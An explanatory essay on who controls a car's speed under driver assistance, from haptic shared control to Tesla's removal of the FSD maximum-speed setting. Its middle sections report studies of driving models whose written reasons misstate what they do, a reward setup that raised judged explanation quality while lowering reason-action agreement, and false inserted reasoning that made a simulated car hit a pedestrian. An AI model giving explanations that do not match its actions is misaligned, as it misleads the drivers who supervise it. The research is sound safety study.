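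The researchers fixed the car's speed in the experiment, and only one participant commented on this, saying that being unable to influence the speed reduced their sense of control. A version with working pedals would be needed to find out how many drivers agree, and whether an accelerator that pushes back would help them as the steering wheel did.

### Adjusting the car without switching it off

Haptic shared control is one kind of cooperative design, in which a driver's input adjusts what the car does without ending assistance. IIHS favours such designs for steering, and under its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1*, lane centring should encourage drivers to share the steering. IIHS reasons that if lane centring switches off whenever drivers adjust the wheel, they learn to leave it alone.

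IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while Tesla's and GM's switched off. Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than owners of the Tesla and GM systems to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

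That is a large difference, but it is based on what people said, and nobody observed their behavior. The two designs also came from different brands, whose customers, instructions and advertising differ too. A bigger problem for the theory is that most owners in every group believed their own system was cooperative, so many Tesla and GM owners were wrong about what would happen if they nudged the wheel. This failure of mode awareness makes it harder to credit the difference to a design feature that many owners misunderstood. Daily experience of the wheel could still have shaped their habits without their being able to describe it.

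Speed controls often let drivers accelerate without losing the assistance but switch off when they brake. In the Porsches, pressing the accelerator overrides the system, which resumes when the driver releases the pedal. Pressing the brake switches it off until the driver turns it on again. A Tesla owner told Nordhoff and De Winter that Autopilot also turned off at a touch of the brake.

The Porsche driver can avoid this by lowering the set speed with the lever. A set speed therefore lets the driver slow down while keeping the assistance, as well as guarding against going too fast. If IIHS is right that people avoid inputs that switch the system off, a car that can be slowed only with the brake should discourage its driver from slowing down. However, this is an inference from steering to speed, and neither IIHS's survey nor the Delft experiment tested it.

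### Learning what the driver likes

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They preferred the style they thought was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than they thought. Their preferences also varied with the situation. A manufacturer could have the car learn a driver's taste so that the driver doesn't have to adjust anything, but copying how that person drives may produce a more aggressive style than they want.

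Later work has mostly supported the finding that people drive differently from how they like a car to drive when they are passengers or supervisors. In the simulator rides in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people had trouble telling driving styles apart, failed to recognise their own, and generally rated it below a more passive one. That study concerned steering, and speed may be easier to judge because the dashboard displays it. *MAVERIC* (2023) starts from the driver's own style and makes it calmer or more aggressive.

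The studies disagree. Schwager and colleagues cite two in which aggressive drivers preferred an aggressive car, and point out that most experiments used a simulator or put the participant in a passenger seat. Their own commuters, driving real cars on roads they knew, mostly wanted to go faster than the system did. The two findings are compatible, because a person can want a car that drives more gently than they do and still think it is too slow if it never exceeds the speed limit.

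Corrections drivers make while the system is on may be a better guide for planning speed than their manual driving. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built a version of the Porsche system that remembers where the driver intervened and changes its planned speed there. It doesn't simply replay the correction, because drivers react late and then overcorrect.

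Suppose the car plans to do 60 km/h along a stretch of road, and the driver presses the accelerator from the 200-metre mark to the 260-metre mark, reaching 70. The software first stretches the intervention backwards by half its length, to allow for the driver's delay:

new start = 200 − 0.5 × (260 − 200) = 170 metres

It then averages the driver's speed with its own:

new speed = (60 + 70) / 2 = 65 km/h

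The system then applies some smoothing and uses the result as the plan for the next drive. If the driver pushes the car to 70 again, the plan rises to 67.5. Changes made with the set-speed lever go into the plan in full, without averaging.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a simulated 4.5 km country road, first with the ordinary system and then with the learning one. The share of driving time affected by an intervention fell from 54.7 to 23.0 per cent. Forty of the 43 rated the learned speeds higher, and the average rating for speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5.

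The size of the improvement is uncertain. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so they knew the road and the simulator better by the time they reached the learning version. The measure also slightly favours the learning system. With the ordinary system, a set speed that the driver had raised counted on every drive, but the learning system carried the raised speed over to later drives, so only new changes counted. Even so, 40 out of 43 is hard to explain by practice alone, and drivers do seem to like a car that learns from their adjustments.

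Drivers found the learning system harder to predict. Their most common complaint was that they could not tell what the car was doing. When the display showed a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h, the car might drive faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier lap. Several participants gave the ordinary system a better overall score for this reason, although they preferred the learning system's speeds. The software also learned from accidental pedal presses, and drivers found it irritating to train the mistake out.

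Replacing a speed setting with learned preferences is also difficult because those preferences vary by place and by driver. Schwager and colleagues report that, in earlier recordings, drivers consistently intervened at a few particular bends on their commute but not at similar ones. Six of the 17 commuters accounted for more than 80 per cent of the cases in which a driver delayed slowing for a lower limit. A single named style such as Chill or Hurry, applied everywhere, cannot reproduce this variation between bends, and a car that learned it on the commute would have no basis for predicting the driver's preferences in an unfamiliar town.

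Drivers also often prefer illegal speeds. Most of the commuters' corrections on straight roads took the car over the limit. A system that learns from such corrections turns a driver's momentary decision to speed into a default, so the car speeds on later days even when the driver hasn't thought about it.

### Fewer surprises and less attention

If a car learned to drive just as its owner liked and seldom needed correcting, the owner would have less reason to watch it. UNECE warns of this danger, and IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* described it in 2020. The idea goes back to Bainbridge's work on plant operators, but the evidence from the road is more recent and less clear-cut.

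According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Volvo S90 drivers became less attentive with Pilot Assist, the car's Level 2 system. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were less likely to lose focus than when they drove manually. Handing over the speed didn't harm their attention in that study, and may have helped it, as long as they still had to steer.

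IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes other drivers using three versions of Pilot Assist. In every group, people ate, groomed themselves or handled electronic devices more often with the system on than with it off. This was true of both light and heavy users. If growing trust were the whole explanation, heavy users should have differed from light users. People may also switch the system on in easy traffic, when they would be more likely to pick up a phone anyway.

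Neither finding tests the claim directly, because the claim is about the same kind of system getting better. Interviews with early FSD users offer a useful contrast. FSD Beta was so erratic that some drivers turned it off when they were tired, since it demanded more attention than driving did. One said, "I don't want to babysit the car". A system that keeps surprising people may therefore keep its users alert, but partly because tired or irritated drivers stop using it. Surprising drivers is not a sensible design goal, and those who kept using FSD Beta reported near misses that they blamed on the car's behaviour.

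By 2026 the surprises had become much rarer. From the volunteers' records, Roth calculates about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement for version 14 of FSD, against 395 for a late release of version 13. At an average of 40 mph, that is about one every 49 hours of driving, compared with one every ten. About three-quarters of the version 14 testers' records contained none. The volunteers are enthusiasts, however, and Roth warns that a few early drives can swing such figures wildly. Improvement was also uneven. Build 14.3.2 brought back phantom braking, so a driver used to weeks without trouble could meet an old fault again right after an update.

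Rarer failures make people safer only if the share that drivers miss doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain. Suppose drivers meet a critical event every 395 miles and fail to catch 1 in 1,000. That makes one uncaught event per 395,000 miles. If events come only every 1,950 miles, drivers can miss almost 5 in 1,000 before uncaught events become more frequent. Safety can therefore improve even if attention declines a good deal, which is the strongest reply to the warning from IIHS. That reply fails if attention collapses, or if the few remaining events develop too fast for a driver who has stopped watching.

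The volunteers' figures cannot show which of these is happening, because a disengagement is recorded only if the driver notices a problem and acts. The count therefore falls both when the car improves and when drivers stop checking. An unwanted speed is easier to overlook than a swerve. For example, a driver who no longer checks the speedometer will not record that the car passed roadworks at 15 mph over the limit.

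## Displays and explanations: what the driver can be shown

A driver who no longer checks the speedometer might still notice a message that the car is about to speed up. A display could therefore make up for some of the lost attention, but only if it shows something true and useful early enough.

### Four kinds of information

Suppose a car is doing 65 mph in a 65 zone and is about to accelerate to 75. Its screen could show four different things:

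| Information | Example | Use to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The system's state | Assistance is on | Knowing who is steering and what the pedals will do |
| What the car has detected | Limit 65, faster cars alongside | Comparing it with the road and spotting mistakes |
| What the car will do next | Speeding up to 75 | Deciding whether to allow it |
| Why | Keeping up with traffic | Judging whether the plan makes sense |

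Displaying the car's next action helps most with an unwanted speed, because the driver can reject a speed of 75 without working out what caused it. But if the message appears only as the car begins to accelerate, the car will already have sped up by the time the driver responds. Showing it three seconds earlier lets the driver respond before the speed changes.

UN rules require Level 2 cars to display the system's state. This does not warn the driver of a particular manoeuvre, but a driver who misunderstands the state may wait for braking that never comes, as George McGee did at Key Largo. Displaying the signs and vehicles the car has detected can reveal a mistake before the car acts on it, but the driver still has to work out what the car will do with a misread speed limit. A reason for the car's behaviour takes longest to use, since the driver has to read it, compare it with the road and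 decide whether to accept it.

### What the car is doing, and why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared spoken messages about a car's actions with messages about the reasons for them. In the Nissan-supported study, 64 students aged 18 to 27 manually drove a 12 km course through city, suburb and highway in a Stanford University simulator. The car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before the braking, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

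Drivers who heard only that the car was braking drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who also heard the reason did so 1.06 times. Among drivers who were not told that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference to how often they ran over the edge.

Drivers felt best about hearing the reason alone and worst about the combined message, even though they drove most safely with it. Messages with a reason also made drivers rate the car more highly on a set of qualities that included helpfulness and reliability. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave the responsibility to the car, while the combined message gave them too much to process, but they did not test either explanation separately.

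The safety result could be due to chance. The team measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and speeding, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. If the six measures were independent and the messages had no effect, the chance of at least one significant difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still be 26 per cent. The finding on feelings is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.

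"Obstacle ahead" is also an unusual reason because it describes something on the road that the driver may need to steer around, whereas "Keeping up with traffic" doesn't point to a hazard. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for telling drivers about the road than for explaining a car's cruising speed.

### Timing, workload and trust

Later experiments also support giving explanations early. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a study in which an automated car encountered situations such as a swerving vehicle or an approaching police car. Depending on the condition, the car explained its plan before reacting, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the car acted.

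Showing drivers more information can also increase their mental workload. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found that trust was highest with explanations designed to help people understand the situation, but these explanations also increased mental workload. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews an experiment in which displaying the car's planned path increased trust, while displaying the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load. This favours showing the car's next move over showing a detailed picture of what other road users will do.

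Wrong explanations can make good driving seem worse. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports a simulated driving study with 232 people in which errors in the explanations lowered ratings of the car's driving ability, although the driving was identical. A plausible explanation might also make poor driving seem better, but the study did not test this.

Trust is a doubtful goal for a Level 2 car because its driver is supposed to keep checking it. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), average trust scores rose from 27.8 without situation information to 30.6 with some and 31.3 with more. This increase is an improvement only if the system deserves the extra trust. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps a supervising driver notice an unwanted cruising speed.

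### Objects, paths and sentences

In a modular car, the planner works from a list of detected objects, and the screen can draw the same list. A cone missing from the screen is then also missing from the planner's input. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) points out that a rule-based planner also keeps a record of its active constraints, candidate plans and safety checks, all causally tied to the path it selects. Such a planner can therefore report correctly which rule set the speed.

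A learned planner need not use a list of detected objects. Engineers can train one part of a network to mark vehicles and signs for the screen and another part to drive, both from the same camera images. The driving part may respond to a shadow that isn't on the screen, or fail to respond to a cyclist that is. Even an accurate display of the road could therefore leave out the cause of the car's behaviour.

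*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test for driving models, addresses this gap by separating visible objects that cause the car's current behaviour from prominent ones that don't affect it. An object display still has some value without that distinction, because a driver who sees a lorry on the road but not on the screen has good reason to be ready to brake.

The planned path is closer to the decision. A screen that draws the trajectory the car's controller is about to follow correctly shows the current plan, though the planner may revise it a moment later. Tesla describes a network that outputs only the next steering and acceleration, so drawing a longer path would require an additional prediction, which could be wrong.

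A line on the road is also a poor way to show speed. In four seconds, a car covers 116 metres at 65 mph and 134 metres at 75 mph. Few drivers would notice that 18-metre difference on a small screen, so the display should give the target speed as a number.

A sentence generated by a language model is the easiest of the three to understand. It is also the hardest to trust, because it can name a real pedestrian and give a sensible reason for slowing down even if neither the sentence nor the pedestrian affected the path.

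### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, output words as well as a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that first generates a short explanation, for instance that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then uses the explanation and the camera data to produce a path about six seconds long.

The model drove better when it wrote reasons. On difficult recorded scenes, its path error was about 12 per cent lower than a version trained to output only paths. It left the road in 11 per cent of 75 simulated scenarios, compared with 17 per cent for the path-only version.

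Training a model only on the quality of its explanations can produce text that reads better but is a worse guide to what the car will do. When Nvidia rewarded a small version of the model only for the quality of its reasons, as judged by another AI model, the average quality score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the score for agreement between reasons and actions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the path error rose slightly. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85 and made the paths more accurate.

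### Do the words affect the path?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by changing their reasons while keeping the camera images the same. For example, they replaced a reason for stopping with a statement that the way was clear. They then measured how far the planned path moved. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase:

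effect = path change after altering the meaning − path change after a paraphrase

For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, a later Nvidia model, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so rewriting the decision had about a fifth of that effect. This is a demanding comparison, because a model without cameras lacks nearly everything it needs to drive.

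The paths of two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, depended more on the presence of text than on its content. Changing the text's meaning had only about 3 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, averaged across the two models. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16 per cent.

Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited reasons. When Alpamayo 1.5's reason included a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, the sides matched in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo's low figure may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that moves slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started.

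Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, had people judge 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each consisting of a reason and a path. They counted a reason as reliable if it was coherent, matched the scene and proposed a safe manoeuvre. Fifty of the 150 reasons failed, mostly because they mentioned something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 had a path that did not match. Only 74 of the 150 outputs, about half, therefore had both a reliable reason and a matching path.

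Mismatches were a useful warning sign. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. However, the researchers chose the examples to cover many kinds of driving, so the rates do not predict how often a driver would see a wrong explanation. They also tried to detect mismatches automatically, but false alarms were common.

### Faithful words can be dangerous

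A match between words and actions does not prove that the words caused the action. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that ORION's stated intention to speed up or slow down usually matched what it did. But when ORION was given a text that made it slow down, the same words in shuffled order had almost exactly the same effect, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over had nearly twice the effect. ORION seems to have produced suitable words and suitable driving from the same images, without using the meaning of the words to decide how to drive.

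Alpamayo 1.5 did use the meaning of its reasons. When the researchers inserted a false statement about a car ahead, the model drove 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. They also put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted a statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model produced its own reasons. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

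Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. If the words influence the path, they help explain it, but a false sentence can cause a crash. If they do not, a false sentence is less likely to cause a crash but may mislead the driver. Alpamayo's training did not include images from this simulator, and it may rely less on words when the images are more familiar, so the researchers treat the size of its response as an upper limit.

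### Does an understandable planner drive worse?

Engineers often assume that a planner that people can understand must be less capable. *TrafficSignBench*, for example, describes written rules as interpretable but says they generalize poorly to complex or unfamiliar situations. The best argument for this view is Elluswamy's point that human preferences are too hard to write as code. Requiring every decision to follow a readable rule could prevent good driving that nobody knows how to describe.

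The measurements only partly support that argument. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports a direct comparison using UniAD, a research model with a learned planner. Andreas Look of Coburg University replaced only the planner and kept the learned perception. Nine of 16 textbook planners scored higher than the original in a photorealistic simulator, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those using the same perception.

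The textbook planners gained nothing when another car steered straight at them, because their forecasts did not include the turn. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the best learned system still did better than the best set of rules. Even the textbook planners used a neural network to detect objects, so they could show which object they were avoiding but not why the network had detected it.

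On another benchmark, nuPlan, the planners received perfect information about nearby objects. In its hard scenarios with reactive traffic, one learned planner scored 69.2 alone and 82.0 with rule-based refinement, while Look's best textbook planner scored 79.3. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that many leading learned planners struggle to match the reliability of rule-based ones in simulations where the car's actions affect what happens next. Combining the two approaches looks more promising than choosing between them.

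Making a learned planner easier to interpret need not make it drive worse. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to concentrate on small, distinct parts of the camera image, and it committed fewer traffic infractions in simulation. The training may have improved the driving for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and a highlighted patch of road falls far short of an explanation. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, rewarded a model for keeping the scene, its reasons and its actions consistent. Their measure of faithfulness improved by 4 and 18 per cent over two other training methods, while driving performance stayed competitive. They accept that a consistent explanation may still not be the real cause of the action.

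The idea that capability and interpretability generally conflict is mostly an assumption, at least for the driving tested so far. All these comparisons used simulation or recorded drives, so they don't show how the two kinds of planner would handle rare events on real roads. The tradeoff hardly arises for cruising speed, because software can calculate the speed from a planned trajectory and display it without changing the planner.

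### Can an explanation replace a control?

Suppose a car is doing 75 in a 65 zone, and the screen displays the true reason, which is that the car is keeping up with traffic. Even with this explanation, a driver who wants to do 65 can only brake or switch the system off, because the driver cannot lower the car's chosen speed.

An explanation of the car's speed helps the driver decide whether to switch the system off. If the car has misread a sign, the mistake may last until the next sign, so switching off could be sensible. If the car is following the traffic, it may stop exceeding the limit when the traffic thins out. An explanation can also satisfy a driver who objected only because the speed seemed to be a mistake.

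An explanation can show the driver why the car is travelling at a certain speed, but it doesn't let the driver's own reasons affect that speed. The driver may have reasons that the car cannot detect, such as worn tyres, a nervous passenger or a previous speeding fine. A control lets those reasons affect the speed, as the tracking condition for meaningful human control requires.

Information can also fail to help when the controls are hard to use in time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which a car braked for no reason. Twenty-five of 32 drivers could not override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Half of the drivers had received information like that in an owner's manual, so even if all 16 uninformed drivers failed, at least nine informed drivers did too. The study tested emergency braking and advance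 instructions, not cruising speed and a live display, but it shows that drivers who know about a system may still be unable to correct it.

A better design would combine the two. Three seconds before accelerating, the car could display "75 to match traffic" and offer a button to stay at 65. The driver would know the speed and the reason in time to refuse, and could do so without turning the assistance off. For the refusal to last, the car would have to treat 65 as a maximum until the driver changed it, rather than propose 75 again at the next gap in traffic.

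## Tesla removes the maximum speed setting, October 2025 to 2026

Until October 2025, Tesla drivers in the United States could set a maximum speed for FSD, such as 65 mph, by rolling a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025) reports that Tesla began releasing version 14 to customers on 7 October 2025. In this version, the scroll wheel selected a driving style, and drivers could no longer set a maximum speed.

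### From a target to a ceiling to a style

Tesla removed the driver's speed setting in two steps. In FSD version 11, the driver could enter a speed and the car would go to it. The first step came in October 2024, when version 12.5.6 turned that speed into a ceiling on highways and Tesla renamed it "Max Speed". TeslaOracle's *FSD 12.5.6* quotes Chuck Cook, an owner who tests FSD, as saying that Tesla AI engineer Phil Duan told him the software picks its own speed, up to the maximum the driver has selected. The Hurry profile could bring the car closer to that maximum but not past it.

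Version 14 of Tesla's FSD removed the driver's maximum speed setting. Ali's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla told owners that the car would determine its speed from the driver's profile, the speed limit and surrounding traffic. The scroll wheel would now change the profile instead of the "precise max speed offset". Tesla added that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed". Each profile apparently still has a maximum, but Tesla chooses it and gives no figure in the notes.

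The first release had four profiles. Version 14.1.2 added a fifth, Mad Max, soon afterwards. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, suggested that it would be most useful in tedious driving conditions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature*. Tesla defines all five in its owner's manual:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Not described |
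| Chill | Not described | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes |
| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes |

Only a driver who picks Sloth can know the car's top speed in advance, and then only if the car has detected the right limit. A driver who picks Standard has to learn how fast "normal" is on each road. Besides the limit and the traffic, the car uses navigation data and historical data from other Teslas. The driver can see the sign and the traffic but cannot look up how fast other Teslas usually take the road.

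Tesla also made Sloth the default in software version 2025.44, replacing Standard, for new cars and for owners using FSD for the first time, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners*. This makes sense because newcomers now start with the profile that is easiest to predict. The change affects other drivers less, since the car keeps the last profile they chose for the next drive.

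### Later releases

Tesla had not restored the maximum speed setting in the US version by late November 2026, when it began releasing version 15. In July it had extended the speed profiles to cars with an older computer through a reduced version called v14 Lite. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.3* (2026) list the same profiles except Mad Max.

In the notes for version 14.2.2.5, which Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026) dates to 17 August 2026, Tesla added a warning that the car's speed may differ from the limit and that "the driver is responsible for controlling the vehicle speed at all times". A few lines later, it told owners that the wheel no longer sets a precise maximum. Tesla's software differs between markets, so US owners may not have received this wording, but Tesla also tells them in the manual that they are driving the car at all times.

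Version 15 went first to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, according to Schock's *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (2026). Cars with the older computer will stay on v14 Lite. Tesla promised that the car would choose more natural speeds in school zones and bad weather and be able to slow down for speed cameras, according to the Chinese version of its announcement in 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026).

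The announcement also promised a new display, Reality View, that would let owners see and control FSD's planned actions. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea, 2026) describes a display of the car's planned turns and parking space, rather than its upcoming speed. Control was limited even for parking. When the tester Sawyer Merritt tapped a different space, nothing happened, and he had to switch to manual driving, select the space and turn FSD on again.

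Tesla kept a driver-set offset in Europe, although a November 2026 update cut the maximum from 50 to 10 per cent, according to 五环短视频's *特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回* (2026).

### Speeds drivers have reported

Tesla gives no speeds for four of its five profiles, so their speeds are known only from drivers' speedometer readings. In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid tested version 14.1.4 in his 2024 Model 3. During school hours, when he could see no children, he selected Standard and let the car drive past a school. It passed at 30 mph while its screen displayed a limit of 20.

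Teslarati's *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far* gives one writer's impressions of a slightly later version. The two accounts compare as follows:

| Profile | Version 14.1.4 (Magid) | Version 14.2.1 (Teslarati) |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Within the limit | Not reported |
| Chill | A couple of mph over | Not reported |
| Standard | 5 to 10 mph over, including about 70 in a 65 zone and 30 in a 20 school zone | 4 to 5 mph over |
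| Hurry | 75 in a 65 zone | 10 mph over and no more |
| Mad Max | Not tried | Similar to surrounding traffic |

This evidence is thin because each account comes from one driver over a short period, and neither records the traffic during each run, which matters because the car adjusts to it. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese report from August, adds that some owners found Standard too fast while others saw Mad Max drive below the limit. It gives no speeds or version numbers for these complaints.

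The school-zone run is more useful than the rest because a single case is enough to show that the car could speed in a school zone. The screen showed the correct limit, so a misread sign cannot explain the speed. At 30 mph, the car had 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have had at 20 mph.

Drivers would have found this speed hard to predict from the car's behaviour on the freeway. A driver who had seen Standard do 70 mph in a 65 mph zone might have expected it to add 5 mph everywhere and pass the school at 25 mph. A driver who assumed a fixed percentage would have expected about 21.5 mph. Since the 2023 recall, drivers had been able to enter offsets only as percentages. Tesla's software now drove at 30 mph in a 20 mph zone, 50 per cent over the limit.

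A version 13 driver could have rolled the maximum down to 20 before reaching the school. The nearest equivalent in version 14 is to roll the wheel to Sloth, which Magid found stayed within the limit. Drivers can therefore still ask for legal speeds, but they can no longer choose any other particular speed or combine a legal speed with another profile's lane behaviour.

Teslarati's writer had nearly the opposite complaint. Hurry would do 65 in a 55 zone and go no faster, regardless of traffic. That made it easy to predict, but he wanted the car to do 75 in a 65 zone if everyone else did. He also disliked the gap in speed between neighbouring profiles. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, he met traffic in the low to mid-80s on a 55 mph road. With traffic at 80, switching down one profile from Mad Max to Hurry would cut the car's speed by 15 mph, and he said the abrupt drop shifted his body forward.

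### Tesla's argument and its weak points

Duan explained the reasoning in October 2024, a year before version 14. In a post that Magid reproduces, he called set speed "a legacy concept from cruise control". He wrote that the user would pick a destination and a style, and FSD would "just do the right thing", including driving at the most appropriate speed. He also wrote that "almost all user inputs are considered errors" in FSD. After version 14 came out, he posted, "Turns out max speed was still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether."

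*Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, a post on the blog of accessory seller EVANNEX, quotes Elluswamy's early August 2026 reply to an FSD tester who hoped the setting would never return. "Max speed control is an anti pattern," he wrote, adding that Tesla was working on learning users' implied preferences. In software design, an anti-pattern is a common solution that looks helpful but tends to cause more trouble than it prevents. Elluswamy did not say what trouble he thought the setting caused, so most of the argument has to come from Duan.

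Duan's history is correct, but it does not support his conclusion. He described set speed as a target for the car to match, which is how version 11 worked. By the time he wrote, version 12.5.6 had already replaced the highway target with a ceiling. The car can drive at any speed below a ceiling, so a ceiling does not conflict with software that picks a suitable speed for each bend and junction. Tesla has also kept another legacy of cruise control, the driver's responsibility for speed.

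The claim that FSD will do the right thing assumes that the car has the information it needs. Electrek objected in July 2026 that a preset mode lacks the driver's knowledge, which the old offset let drivers apply. Weather, battery range and local enforcement are obvious examples, though the car has some information about each. It can measure its battery and detect rain, and version 15 can slow for speed cameras. It is less likely to have information that a particular bridge ices over before the road does, or that police often wait at the bottom of a certain hill.

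A driver might set a maximum speed to extend battery range. The energy a car spends on air resistance over each mile rises with the square of its speed, so slowing from 75 to 65 mph cuts it by about 25 per cent. The car can calculate that saving, but not whether the driver would rather arrive late than stop to charge. A maximum of 65 mph lets the driver make that choice. Sloth may not hold the car to 65 on a road with a 75 mph limit, because the manual specifies only that it stays under the limit.

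In his remark about errors, Duan may have meant that drivers often enter the wrong speed, but more likely he meant that the software has fallen short whenever a driver has to enter anything. On that reading, removing the control removes evidence of the software's error without correcting it. A driver who would once have lowered the maximum from 70 to 65 may now put up with 70. Tesla then receives one fewer input, even though the car is no better at choosing a speed.

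The complaint that the maximum speed setting was complex is fairer. TeslaOracle reports that the change from "Auto Set Speed" to "Max Speed" confused some owners, and working out a speed from a percentage above the detected limit takes some arithmetic. But the profiles are simple to operate partly because they combine choices that drivers may want to make separately. Teslarati's writer liked Mad Max's speed in fast traffic but disliked its attempts to pass slower cars in the right lane, so he sometimes switched to Hurry and had to accept its lower speed. According to IT之家, many owners would prefer to set the speed themselves and let the profile control only the driving style.

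An update can also change how a profile behaves without changing its name, whereas a maximum of 65 mph would mean the same thing after an update. IT之家 reports that the profiles' behaviour shifts between updates, sometimes considerably, and Teslarati's writer thought Hurry had worked better in earlier versions.

A driver who finds the car too fast can roll the scroll wheel to a calmer profile, which keeps FSD on but also changes the lane behaviour. A driver already in Sloth has no calmer profile left, even if the car is too fast for thick fog. Pressing the brake, steering manually or pressing the scroll wheel cancels FSD. The accelerator is not on Tesla's list of ways to cancel, so the driver can use it to go faster and keep FSD on.

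Some owners told IT之家 that they often switch FSD off because its speed doesn't suit them. Electrek's writer decided to use it on the highway and drive side streets himself. If Tesla wants to reduce driver input, this is a poor outcome, because those drivers now do all the driving on roads where they might once have just adjusted the maximum speed.

### What can be said for profiles

Traffic flow is the most practical argument for letting the car choose its speed. When a car does 65 and everyone else does 75, other vehicles constantly close on it and change lanes around it. Its driver may have set the maximum miles earlier and forgotten it. A car that monitors traffic can adjust without waiting for a distracted driver to notice.

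However, a ceiling causes this problem only when the driver sets it too low, and a driver who wants to keep up can set it to 75. Tesla's default, Sloth, causes it by design because it stays under the limit even when the surrounding traffic exceeds it. Tesla evidently accepts that some drivers will go slower than those around them, so it must object to letting them choose the exact speed.

Profiles do prevent some mistakes. In Norman's story, a car accelerated on an exit ramp because the driver had forgotten the set speed. A car that chooses a speed for each road should not do this. Version 13 had already largely solved this problem, because the car could drive well below its maximum speed setting. Drivers can also forget which profile they selected. If someone selects Hurry for a late drive to the airport, it will still be selected the next morning when they drive past a school.

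A better argument for removing the control is that a separate speed cap may put a learned planner in situations unlike those it was trained on. A company that trains only for its own profiles also has fewer combinations to test. But Tesla sold version 13 with a maximum speed setting for most of a year.

Duan's reasoning works much better for a car without a supervising driver. A taxi passenger names a destination and perhaps asks the driver to hurry, but few would expect to set the maximum speed. Magid sees the change as a step towards such a car, but objects that "we're not there yet". The person in a Tesla running FSD is still legally the driver and so, unlike a taxi passenger, is responsible for the speed. Electrek similarly asks Tesla to return the control if it wants drivers to be accountable for the speed.

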